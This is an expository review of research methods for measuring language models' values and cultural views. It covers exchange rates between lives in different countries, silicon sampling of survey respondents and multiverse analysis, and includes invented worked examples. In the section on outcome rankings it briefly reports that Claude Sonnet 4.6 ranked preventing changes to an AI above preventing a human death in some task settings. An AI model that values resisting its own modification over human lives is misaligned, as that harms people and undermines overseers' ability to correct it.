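Forcing a choice does not by itself create a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that when two options are nearly tied, GPT-4o often answers "A" whatever A is. Offered $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever came first, but it took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. If the model always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%, which counts as indifference. Khan and colleagues also averaged over both orders and still found a ranking, so something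 other than position made GPT-4o favour certain countries.

A consistent preference for one nation could still be just a tie-breaker. Suppose someone thinks all lives are equal and breaks ties alphabetically. She would save a Brazilian rather than a Nigerian 20 times out of 20, which would appear as a very strong preference in Thurstone's model. But she would save two Nigerians rather than one Brazilian, because her tie-breaker applies only when the numbers are equal. Someone who really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones would let two Americans die to save one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life, so their results can't distinguish a tie-breaker from a real exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers, which counts in their favour.

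The neutral answer may also be the less informative one. Developers train assistants to avoid offence, and "no preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring any country's people when asked outright, even if its choices imply a ranking. Kerche and colleagues found some support for this idea, as about 16% of their country comparisons ended in a refusal or a tie. The share was highest for insulting questions, such as which country's people are uglier or more stupid, and lowest for questions on topics such as safety and political stability. They suspect that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid judging people but not societies.

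If so, the hidden tendency could matter wherever a model must choose without a neutral option, such as when ranking applications for aid. But the model might also reason before answering. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an online post, quotes a comment in which Mazeika reports that letting models reason brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

A small change to Khan and colleagues' experiment would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the "no preference" option and ask GPT-4o to choose between saving one person from Japan and two from the United States. A model that valued all lives equally would save the two, so an answer of "no preference" would suggest that GPT-4o's neutrality is automatic. If GPT-4o saved the one Japanese person, that would support the exchange rate.

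The retest covers only GPT-4o, and Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of estimating new exchange rates. The retest therefore weakens the claim that GPT-4o ranks nations, but does not show what the exchange rates would have been with a neutral option. Other models may be less likely to stay neutral. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 forced-choice prompts and scored how readily they committed to a region. The scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5, and the high-scoring models named a region even when told that the options were equivalent.

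### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but none of these changes gave the model a different reason for choosing.

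Trhlik and colleagues varied the task. A model had to make the same choice to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script, or with no task. One line before the question set the task, and another after it told the model to reason within that task before answering. They tested five models and collected over 1.2 million decisions.

In their first experiment, Trhlik and colleagues adapted Kerche and colleagues' study to 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were subjective (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture), and two were more factual (democracy and life expectancy). For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings. With five models, six traits and ten pairs of settings, that made 300 tests. Chance alone would make about 15 of them significant, but 111 (37%)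 were.

Trhlik and colleagues also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, as a stricter comparison than chance. Rewording produced significant differences in 3 of 30 tests (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) for the setting. With only 30 tests, the true rate for rewording could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, even if the tests were independent. Still, the setting probably matters more than the wording, at least for this model.

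Not all of these shifts concern values. The setting changed the choices in 40% of the tests on subjective traits, but also in 31% of those on democracy and life expectancy. If a model's answer about where people live longest changes with the setting, the model is being inconsistent about a fact. The two kinds of trait differ more clearly in the size of the shifts. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gap between the average ranks of the northern and southern countries, which moved across settings by 1.9 places on subjective traits and by only 0.4 on factual ones.

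On the subjective traits, three of the five models (Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) leaned towards the Global South. Their developers are French, Chinese and American, so the developer's country does not explain the lean. Compared with its own average, every model shifted towards the South when writing a vlog and towards the North when given no task. Kerche and colleagues asked their questions without a task, so they may have used the setting most favourable to the North.

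The five models did not include GPT-4o-mini, so this is not a failed replication of Kerche and colleagues' result for that model. Four subjective traits are also a small sample of the original 311 comparisons, and a different four might have favoured the North. But Kerche and colleagues describe the bias as an intrinsic feature of generative AI, and that claim is hard to maintain if three recent models lean the other way on some of the same questions.

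### A stable order with unstable details

The second experiment adapted Mazeika and colleagues' method to 50 outcomes, including saving lives in seven regions of the world, gaining or owing money, saving animals, a nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each setting. The table shows how much the results of both experiments depended on the setting.

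| Model | Significant differences in choices between countries (of 60 tests) | Outcomes that changed rank significantly between at least two settings | Change in the median exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

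The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. The average rank correlation between pairs of settings was 0.96, and saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which still ranked above owing it.

A correlation that high can hide a lot of movement. Take 50 outcomes in five categories of ten, where everything in one category always ranks above everything in the next. If someone shuffles the ten outcomes within each category at random, the expected rank correlation with the original order is

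1 − 6 × (5 × 165) / (50 × 2,499) ≈ 0.96

where 165 is the expected sum of squared changes in rank when ten items are shuffled. Even reversing the order within every category would leave a correlation of 0.92. The same arithmetic weakens Mazeika and colleagues' checks on wording and language, because a high correlation across a very mixed set of outcomes says little about the order of eleven countries.

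The models' rankings of outcomes within categories were far from random, but they were less stable than the overall figure suggests. For outcomes about human lives, the average correlation between settings was 0.88, but for Qwen3 30B the correlation between the two settings that differed most was only 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a vlog, and in none in the other settings.

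Exchange rates between outcomes also varied across settings. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rate in each of the five settings by dividing one utility by the other, then divided the largest rate by the smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, averaged over the models. That ratio compares the two most extreme settings; the typical difference between two settings was 1.55-fold. For one pair in ten, the largest rate was more than about 22 times the smallest, but dividing by a utility close to zero can produce enormous ratios from small changes. The value of a life in money, which is easier to interpret, varied 1.89-fold at the median.

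The 2.47 is not a margin of error for the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated their rates from logarithmic curves, which can magnify changes in utility. If the slopes stay the same, halving the gap between two countries' curves lowers a rate of 10 to 3.2, and doubling the gap raises it to 100.

A change of setting may not change a model's values. The vlog script, for instance, is in the user's voice, so a model may choose what a vlogger would probably say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences shift or only the model's prediction of what the user wants. They also argue that a question without a task is itself a setting, because the models then reasoned in a formal style, much as they did for the school essay.

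The evidence supports some claims much better than others. A researcher can say that these models rank saving a life above receiving money, because they did so in every setting. To say that a model ranks lives in Nigeria above lives in Pakistan, she would need to find the same ranking of countries in several settings, with and without a neutral option. To say that it values one life in one country as much as ten in another, she would also need evidence that its choices depend consistently on the number of lives.

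## Do simulated nationalities and demographic groups answer like real ones?

With a persona prompt, researchers ask a model to answer as somebody else rather than give its own preferences. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model used in this way could stand in for survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and called the answers a silicon sample. They argued that GPT-3's biases closely follow demographic lines, whereas others had treated bias as a uniform property of a model. On this view, the right description should bring out the answers of the right group.

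"Out of One, Many" judged GPT-3's simulated survey respondents by four criteria. Their answers should pass for human, let a reader guess the description given to the model, follow naturally from that description, and reproduce the relations between opinions, behaviour and demographics found in human data. GPT-3 predicted votes well for most groups but poorly for people who leaned towards neither party.

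### What counts as recovering a difference?

Suppose people in three countries give average answers of 3, 5 and 7 on a question about trust, and a model playing them gives 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The order is right and the correlation is 1. But the gaps are a quarter of their real size, and the overall average is a point too high. Lin's concordance coefficient penalises both errors:

2r·s_x·s_y / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

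Here r is the correlation, s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two sets of averages, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. In the example, the formula gives only 0.35.

Cohen's d divides the gap between two countries by the spread of answers within them. If simulated people vary less than real people do, d can therefore be too large even when the gap in points is too small.

Simulated respondents also have to reproduce the relations between real people's answers. In Libovický's study, Mistral 7B failed to do this even when its average answers were close to Americans'.

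### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such results depend on the settings. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, using six statements about whether people get what they deserve. The other asks for gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans, and is scored as the difference between the two ratings.

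Nine models, each run at either two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, gave 28 model settings. The prompt included one of three levels of demographic detail: none, age and gender only, or a fuller profile with details such as ethnicity, income and politics. The model received all eight questions at once, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time. This gave 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, and each simulated all 85 people.

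| Criterion | People | Silicon samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and simulated just-world scores | | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Correlation between real and simulated gut-feelings scores | | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the distribution of just-world scores | 0.05 | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from the distribution of gut-feelings scores | 0.03 | 0.07 on average |
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

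The distance in the table is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The human figure is the distance between the answers of random halves of the 85 people.

We can learn little about silicon sampling from some of this variation. In a third of the configurations, the prompt contained no demographic information, so all 85 simulated people were identical and the model could not rank them. With 85 people, correlations whose true value is zero vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the lowest of several dozen would be around −0.26. The lowest values in the first two rows therefore look like chance.

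The human benchmark for the last row is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the people into halves, the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The silicon samples differed from the human benchmark by 0.26, which is only slightly more. But sampling error doesn't explain why the configurations disagreed so much with each other. At temperature zero, their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.37, whereas samples of 85 independent people would produce about 0.10. With everything else fixed, GPT-3.5 gave correlations of 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18 at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

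Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people better on the just-world questionnaire tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the two questionnaires (r = 0.24). How well a configuration matched the distribution of one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it matched the other (r = 0.12).

A simple statistical model shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature of the profile, such as political identity, has a correlation of 0.3 with people's real scores on both questionnaires and a correlation of m with the simulated scores. If nothing else links the simulated scores to the real ones or to each other, simulated scores correlate with the real person's at 0.3 × m, and simulated scores on the two questionnaires correlate with each other at m².

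| How closely the simulation follows the profile (m) | Correlation with the real person | Correlation between questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The last row has the best ranking of people, but its correlation between the questionnaires is three times the real value of 0.26. Adding randomness to the answers brings that correlation closer to the real value but makes the ranking worse. Neither change corrects an average that is too high or too low, so the distribution can be wrong in every row. Cummins did not test this explanation, but other studies have found that models follow profiles much more closely than people do.

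### Re-running the original study

In a second study, Cummins returned to the election-survey data. Argyle and colleagues had taken eleven items from 2016, including age, race, church attendance, ideology and vote, and had GPT-3 predict each of a person's answers from the others. They then measured the association between each pair of items, once in people's answers and once in GPT-3's predictions. Their measure was Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72.

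Cummins used 500 of the roughly 2,400 respondents and tested 66 configurations, combining eleven model settings, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information. Thirteen configurations had too many missing predictions to analyse all eleven items, because models refused to guess people's age, gender or race. Across the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Without the age, gender and race items, all 66 configurations produced a result, and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

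The 0.84 correlation is less reliable because it must have come from a configuration with fewer than 100 complete simulated respondents. The highest correlation among configurations with at least 100 was 0.78. The 0.23 came from Llama 3.3, with the original style of prompt but less background information. Cummins also compared the size of the associations. The average error in V ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 across configurations, compared with 0.05 for the original GPT-3 sample, although the smaller number of respondents may explain part of the difference.

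Choosing the best configuration does not solve the problem unless the researcher already has a lot of human data. GPT-3.5 with a full profile and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it beat only about a quarter of the configurations on the correlation between questionnaires. Cummins also chose the best configuration on half of the people and tested it on the rest. This worked fairly well in the second study, with a correlation of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the other. In the first study, the chosen configuration was almost exactly right for one half of the 85 people (0.169 against a real 0.165) and badly wrong for the other (−0.02 against 0.357).

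### Telling a model its nationality

Khan and colleagues tested nationality prompts on their 180 opinion questions and 15 countries. They treated each set of answers as a point in 180-dimensional space and divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between two countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using some of the questions and people's answers to them. On these figures, another country's survey is a better guide to what people in a country think than a model's answers are.

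The ratio of 6.14 is hard to believe. If the standard deviation of 0.114 between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1, holds for a typical question, two countries differ by about √2 × 0.114, or 0.16. A ratio of 6.14 would then put the models 0.99 away from a country, so they would have to choose one end of the scale almost every time while everyone in the country chose the other. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away, a ratio of roughly 2.5. A mismatch between the coding of the models' answers and that of the survey could produce a figure as high as 6.14. The ratio of 1.94 is more plausible because it corresponds to a gap of 0.31, or nearly one step on a four-point scale.

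Neither ratio shows whether the prompts moved the answers in the right direction. A model's answers could be far from those of every country and still move closer to Japan's when the model is told to be Japanese.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to describe a culture. Models filled in Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, and an algorithm grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. The researchers then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions and compared each result with the six-dimension grouping. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was close to 0 with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more. Real countries' scores followed the same pattern.

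Part of the rise is automatic, because the smaller sets are part of the full set they are compared with. The algorithm uses squared distances, which are sums over dimensions. Even if the six dimensions were unrelated and equally variable, squared distances computed from k of them would correlate with those from all six at √(k/6), which is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five. A fairer test would predict the omitted dimensions from the others.

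Each country was also played by only one of the five models. If one model gives high scores whatever country it plays, its 13 countries may be grouped together for that reason. The near-chance agreement when few dimensions are used is a more useful result. It also occurs with real countries, so it is a reason for caution about cultural dimensions in general, not just about models.

### Countries in roughly the right order, but too close together

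*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) examines what a country's name contributes to simulated survey answers. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey while simulating 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones.

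When the description gave only gender, age and birth year, Qwen's median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while a full profile with 20 details lowered it to 0.44. The model seems to associate certain answers with each country, and adding information about the respondent does not improve the correlation.

The expectation correlated more strongly for trust in the police, parliament and courts (near 0.80) than for health, safety or income. Wang suggests that models recover what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents report about themselves.

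The answer format affected even the order of countries. Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, and on 10 of these the numbers ran against the direction of the question. The correlation was −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The prompts for these questions gave only a range of numbers. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words, including the country's name improved the ranking on most of the reversed questions too. A researcher who used only numbers could have concluded that the model had reversed the differences between European countries in attitudes to homosexuality, when it had probably misread the scale.

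The sizes of the differences were much further off. The simulated averages varied 0.22 times as much as the real ones when only the country's name was added to the basic description, and 0.28 times as much with the full profile. Errors in level and spread made concordance 87% lower than the correlations alone would have allowed. Averaging neighbouring countries' real results gave a similar ranking (median correlation 0.55) and much smaller errors in level, 0.056 compared with Qwen's 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1.

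Larger models have the same problem with everyday norms. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. The models had to estimate the average rating in a named society rather than play a person.

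| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

For a single scenario, the product of the two columns is the slope of the line that predicts the model's estimates from the survey's. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.10 to 0.16, so if people in one society rate a behaviour one point higher than people in another, the model's estimates differ by only about a tenth to a sixth of a point. The model's estimates vary half as much as the survey's, and most of that variation doesn't match the real differences between societies.

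The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people who saw a moral problem with a behaviour called it vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues think people may write more explicitly about differences over such behaviours. They noticed the pattern in GPT-5's answers and correctly predicted it for the other three models.

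Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread. But when the researchers combined four countries with four languages, the added spread matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

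The human ratings are an imperfect standard, since on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 about students specifically raised its correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But among the 90 sets of real ratings, the American set ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness to the models' default ratings. For these norms at least, the models' default answers are closer to their estimates of American ratings than to the real ones.

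### Exaggerated profiles and missing individuals

In these studies, simulated respondents differ too little between countries, but they can differ too much between kinds of people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, matched 14,000 respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey with simulated counterparts. Each counterpart's profile listed the real respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini used these profiles to answer 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion.

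The profile explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. People who share a profile still disagree, because much of what shapes an opinion isn't in the profile. The simulated people mostly lacked this individual variation. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not restore it, since its answers varied between runs by only 12% of the variation that the profile left unexplained in people.

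The exaggeration was greatest on questions about authority and trust. The profile produced more than five times as much variation in both models as in people on whether children should learn obedience above all. The models' answers depended heavily on whichever personal value sounded most like the question. For example, among people, country was the best predictor of support for reducing income differences, accounting for 36% of the predictable variation, while belief in equal treatment accounted for 14%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67%.

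Country accounted for an average of 32% of the predictable variation in people's answers, 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. These shares aren't directly comparable because the total predictable variation differed. Measured against the variance of human answers, country contributed 6.0% in people, 8.7% in Gemini and 3.7% in GPT-5-mini. On this measure, GPT-5-mini flattened national differences and Gemini exaggerated them. Country's share was still lower in Gemini than in people because Gemini exaggerated the other differences more.

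The models' answers were also too strongly correlated with each other. Suchecki and Florès calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions the 15 answers contain. The ratio was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. For 15 questions, it equals 15 / (1 + 14r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between answers to different questions. The typical correlation is therefore about 0.20 in people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models, as one would expect if a few features of the profile drive most of the answers.

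Some groups were almost absent from the simulated responses. One in five real respondents was not at all interested in politics, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" 89% of the time.

For the matched individuals, the models' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.28 and 0.26. A regression trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.44 using the same profiles. Wang found a median correlation of only 0.03 within countries, but with smaller models and without the ratings of personal values.

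The choice of group matters too. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models' answers to 68 questions about work with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. They changed one detail of a profile at a time and measured how far the models' answers moved, in standard deviations of the human answers.

| Detail changed | Difference between real groups | Shift in the models' answers |
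|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Gender | None significant | 0.06 |

These differences are about the right size, and the simulated answers did not introduce a gender stereotype. But each simulated employee used less of the answer scale than a real employee did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19. When results were averaged over models, there were also significant effects along four of seven causal paths where the real data showed none, so a researcher relying on the simulation could have published a false finding about Lithuanian workplaces.

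Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several such comparisons into a score from 0 to 1. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.61. The real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates answers with the same distributions and correlations as a given data set, scored 0.82 when fitted only to the answers of the other 163 employees, which the models did not have. The sample is small and three-quarters female, so the study may have missed modest gender differences.

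Results across many countries are similarly mixed. Suchecki and Florès cite Chen and colleagues' comparison of models with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which the models recovered most demographic differences but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

### Which details help?

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) examined when profiles work. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. From each survey they took the ten questions with the most disagreement among respondents and the ten with the least. Each profile contained five attributes.

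Profiles brought the distribution of the models' answers closer to the human one. With profiles, the match was better on the questions that divided people most, whereas without them it was better on the questions where most people agreed. Profiles built from the five attributes most strongly correlated with the answer in the survey data worked better than those built from five attributes the model had picked from the list of questions. A model may therefore be able to use a relevant fact about someone without being able to identify which facts are relevant.

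However, Fröhling and colleagues compared only the distributions for the whole population. If half the people answer yes, a model that also answers yes half the time matches perfectly, even if it gives the wrong answer for every person. A model can also do well on questions that divide people by scattering its answers, much as near-random models seemed to represent evenly divided groups in the census data. The study shows that profiles can bring the range of opinion closer to the real one, but not that they assign opinions to the right groups.

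### Predicting the effects of experiments

Silicon samples have done better at a different task, predicting the effects of experimental treatments. Cummins cites work by Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. It tended to overestimate the effects, so researchers would need to scale its estimates down.

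Predicting treatment effects is easier than comparing countries in one important respect. A treatment effect is the difference between the answers to two versions of a survey given to the same population, so a constant error in the model's answers cancels out. The error may not cancel in a comparison between countries, because it can differ by country. Wang found that Qwen's answers were on average 0.36 points too high for Finland and 1.40 too high for Bulgaria, so a comparison of the two would be off by about a point even if everything else were right. The experiments were also all American, so a good result on them is little evidence that a model can distinguish Finns from Bulgarians.

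More information about each person also helps models simulate their answers. Wang reports that Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from interviews or earlier survey answers. These matched the real people's answers 82% to 86% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This approach can't replace a survey of a group nobody has interviewed.

Another reply is that role-play may hide what a model knows about a group. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2025) reversed the task by asking four models to infer readers' countries from what those readers had found hard to understand in English book reviews. The readers were from India, Mexico and the United States. The models did better with real readers' difficulties than with simulated ones, so they could recognise some national differences in real behaviour that simulation had failed to reproduce.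 For individual readers, however, accuracy fell and the advantage of real difficulties over simulated ones almost disappeared.

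## How would a multiverse analysis of a cultural claim be run?

Cummins's 252 configurations gave such different results that any one of them, reported alone, could have misled readers. A multiverse analysis turns this kind of check into a standard method. The researcher lists the defensible options at every step of a study, runs every combination (called a specification) and reports all the results. Short et al. (2026) point out in *Multicurious* that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

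Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing Durante and colleagues' study of ovulation and voting. That study had also reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012 in the first of two studies). To test this, Durante and colleagues had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of a woman's next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took alternatives from the team's other papers where they could, including four more definitions of the fertile days. After removing inconsistent combinations, they had 120 versions of the first data set and 210 of the second.

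The effect on religiosity was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions. In the second study, it was significant in 42% of versions, the effect on voting in 46%, and the effect on social attitudes in 49%. The result for social attitudes depended mainly on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. It was nearly always significant if they counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend removing such ambiguity at its source, which they call deflating the multiverse. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the 120 versions to 40.

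Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a graph and a statistical test. The graph plots the estimates from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the options used for each one. One of their examples is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Critics had replied in four letters, disagreeing about the correct analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and only 37 were significant.

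### 144 ways to compare two models

Suppose a paper reports that Model A is more individualist than Model B. The researchers asked both models how much they agreed with 20 statements about work and family, and scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most individualist. A scored 9.5 points higher than B.

Another researcher lists six choices behind this result. One is the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's message. Combining the options for each choice gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 specifications. The table gives invented results. Each gap is A's score minus B's, averaged over all specifications that use the option.

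| Choice | Options | Average gap | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English; Chinese | 5; −1 | 58% |
| Order of answers | "Agree" first; "disagree" first | 4; 0 | 26% |
| Neutral answer | Absent; present | 3; 1 | 6% |
| System prompt | None; "You are a helpful assistant"; "You are a careers adviser" | 3; 2; 1 | 4% |
| Scoring | Share of individualist answers; average rating; most common answer | 3; 2; 1 | 4% |
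| Refusals | Leave out refused answers; leave out the whole question for both models | 2.5; 1.5 | 2% |

To keep the example simple, each choice has the same effect whatever the others are. The gap for any specification is then the overall average of 2, plus the amount by which each option's average differs from 2. The original paper used average ratings and the first option for everything else, which gives

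2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 9.5

Across the 144 specifications, the gap ranges from −6.5 to 10.5, with a median of 2. It has the claimed sign in 98 of them (68%). Only one specification gives a larger gap than the original paper's, so that paper's choices happened to favour its claim.

To find which choice affects the gap most, the researcher compares specifications that differ in only one choice. Switching from Chinese to English always raises the gap by 6 points. Two results that are 6 points apart have a variance of 9, and the variance of all 144 results is 15.6, so language accounts for 58% of the total variance.

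Changing one choice at a time, as Khan and colleagues did with their cover letters, is a common way to check a result, but it would miss the problem in this example. Eight specifications differ from the original by a single choice, and they give gaps between 3.5 and 10.5. All eight support the claim, although 46 of the 144 specifications contradict it.

### Which choices change the question?

If model A is more individualist than model B, the difference should hold whether "agree" is listed first or last. The claim doesn't require the difference to hold in Chinese too. Many people use a model in only one language, so they encounter only the gap in that language. The careers adviser prompt also changes the question, because the model may then answer as an adviser would.

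Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler’s Guide to the Multiverse*, sort choices by whether the options are equivalent. Equivalent options belong in one multiverse. If one option is clearly better, the researcher should use it and drop the rest. If the options measure different effects, each effect needs its own analysis. Here is the invented example again, with the languages and the adviser role separated.

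| System prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None or "helpful assistant" | 48 of 48 positive, median 5.5 | 21 of 48 positive, median −0.5 |
| Careers adviser | 23 of 24 positive, median 4 | 6 of 24 positive, median −2 |

A is clearly more individualist than B in English, but in Chinese the direction of the difference depends on arbitrary choices. The overall median of 2 doesn't describe the result in either language. A reader who saw only that median and the 68% would conclude that A is probably a little more individualist than B.

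The order of the answer options still changes the gap by 4 points, more than any other choice except language. Averaging over both orders is reasonable here, but it would be better to ask every question in both orders from the start and score the answers together, which would reduce the multiverse to 72 specifications.

Offering a neutral answer is harder to classify. It might only let a model with no preference avoid a forced choice, or it might change what the question measures. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral answer, its ranking of lives by country disappeared. Del Giudice and Gangestad advise treating such uncertain cases as exploratory, so the researcher should report the results with and without the neutral answer separately.

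The analysis should leave out some options, such as recording refusals as the middle answer or scoring a model on one of the 20 statements when all 20 are available. Del Giudice and Gangestad describe a multiverse on teenagers' well-being in which more than 15,000 of the measures were shortened versions of longer questionnaires. One of those questionnaires has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, but a single question from it would have a reliability of only about 0.14.

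### Why 144 specifications are not 144 tests

The specifications share most of their data, so it is wrong to calculate the probability of the 98 to 46 split as if the 144 gaps were independent. That calculation assumes that about half the gaps would be positive if the models were equally individualist, and it gives a probability of about 0.00002 for a split at least this uneven.

Scoring and refusals only change how the researcher analyses answers she already has. The other four choices produce 24 sets of answers, and she analyses each set in six ways. All 24 sets also use the same 20 statements. If A happens to give unusually individualist answers to three of them, the gap rises in nearly every specification. If chance errors in any two specifications have a correlation of 0.5, the design-effect formula gives

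144 / (1 + 143 × 0.5) ≈ 2

so the 144 results carry about as much information as two independent ones. The hurricane data illustrate the same problem. All but about 20 of the 1,728 estimates had the predicted sign, which looks overwhelming until one remembers that they all describe the same storms.

Simonsohn and colleagues therefore test the curve as a whole. They shuffle the hurricanes' names at random, so that any link between names and deaths is due to chance, and run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when there is no effect. The shuffled data keep every other feature of the original, including the overlap between specifications, so the test accounts for it without a separate calculation.

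For two models, the researcher can shuffle the model labels on the answers. She tosses a coin for each statement and, if it lands heads, swaps A's and B's answers to that statement in all 24 sets. She then recalculates the 144 gaps and their median, repeats the procedure 5,000 times, and calculates the p-value as in Helm and Priebe's permutation test.

For each statement, the analyst has to swap the answers in all 24 sets or in none. If she tossed a separate coin for each set, the swaps would partly cancel out, the shuffled medians would be too close to zero, and the p-value would be too small.

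The same method can test whether the gap depends on language. In that case she swaps the English and Chinese gaps for a statement instead of swapping the models. The test results might look like this:

| Comparison | Observed | Shuffles at least as extreme | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, all specifications | 2 | 870 of 5,000 | 0.17 |
| A and B in English | 5 | 16 of 5,000 | 0.003 |
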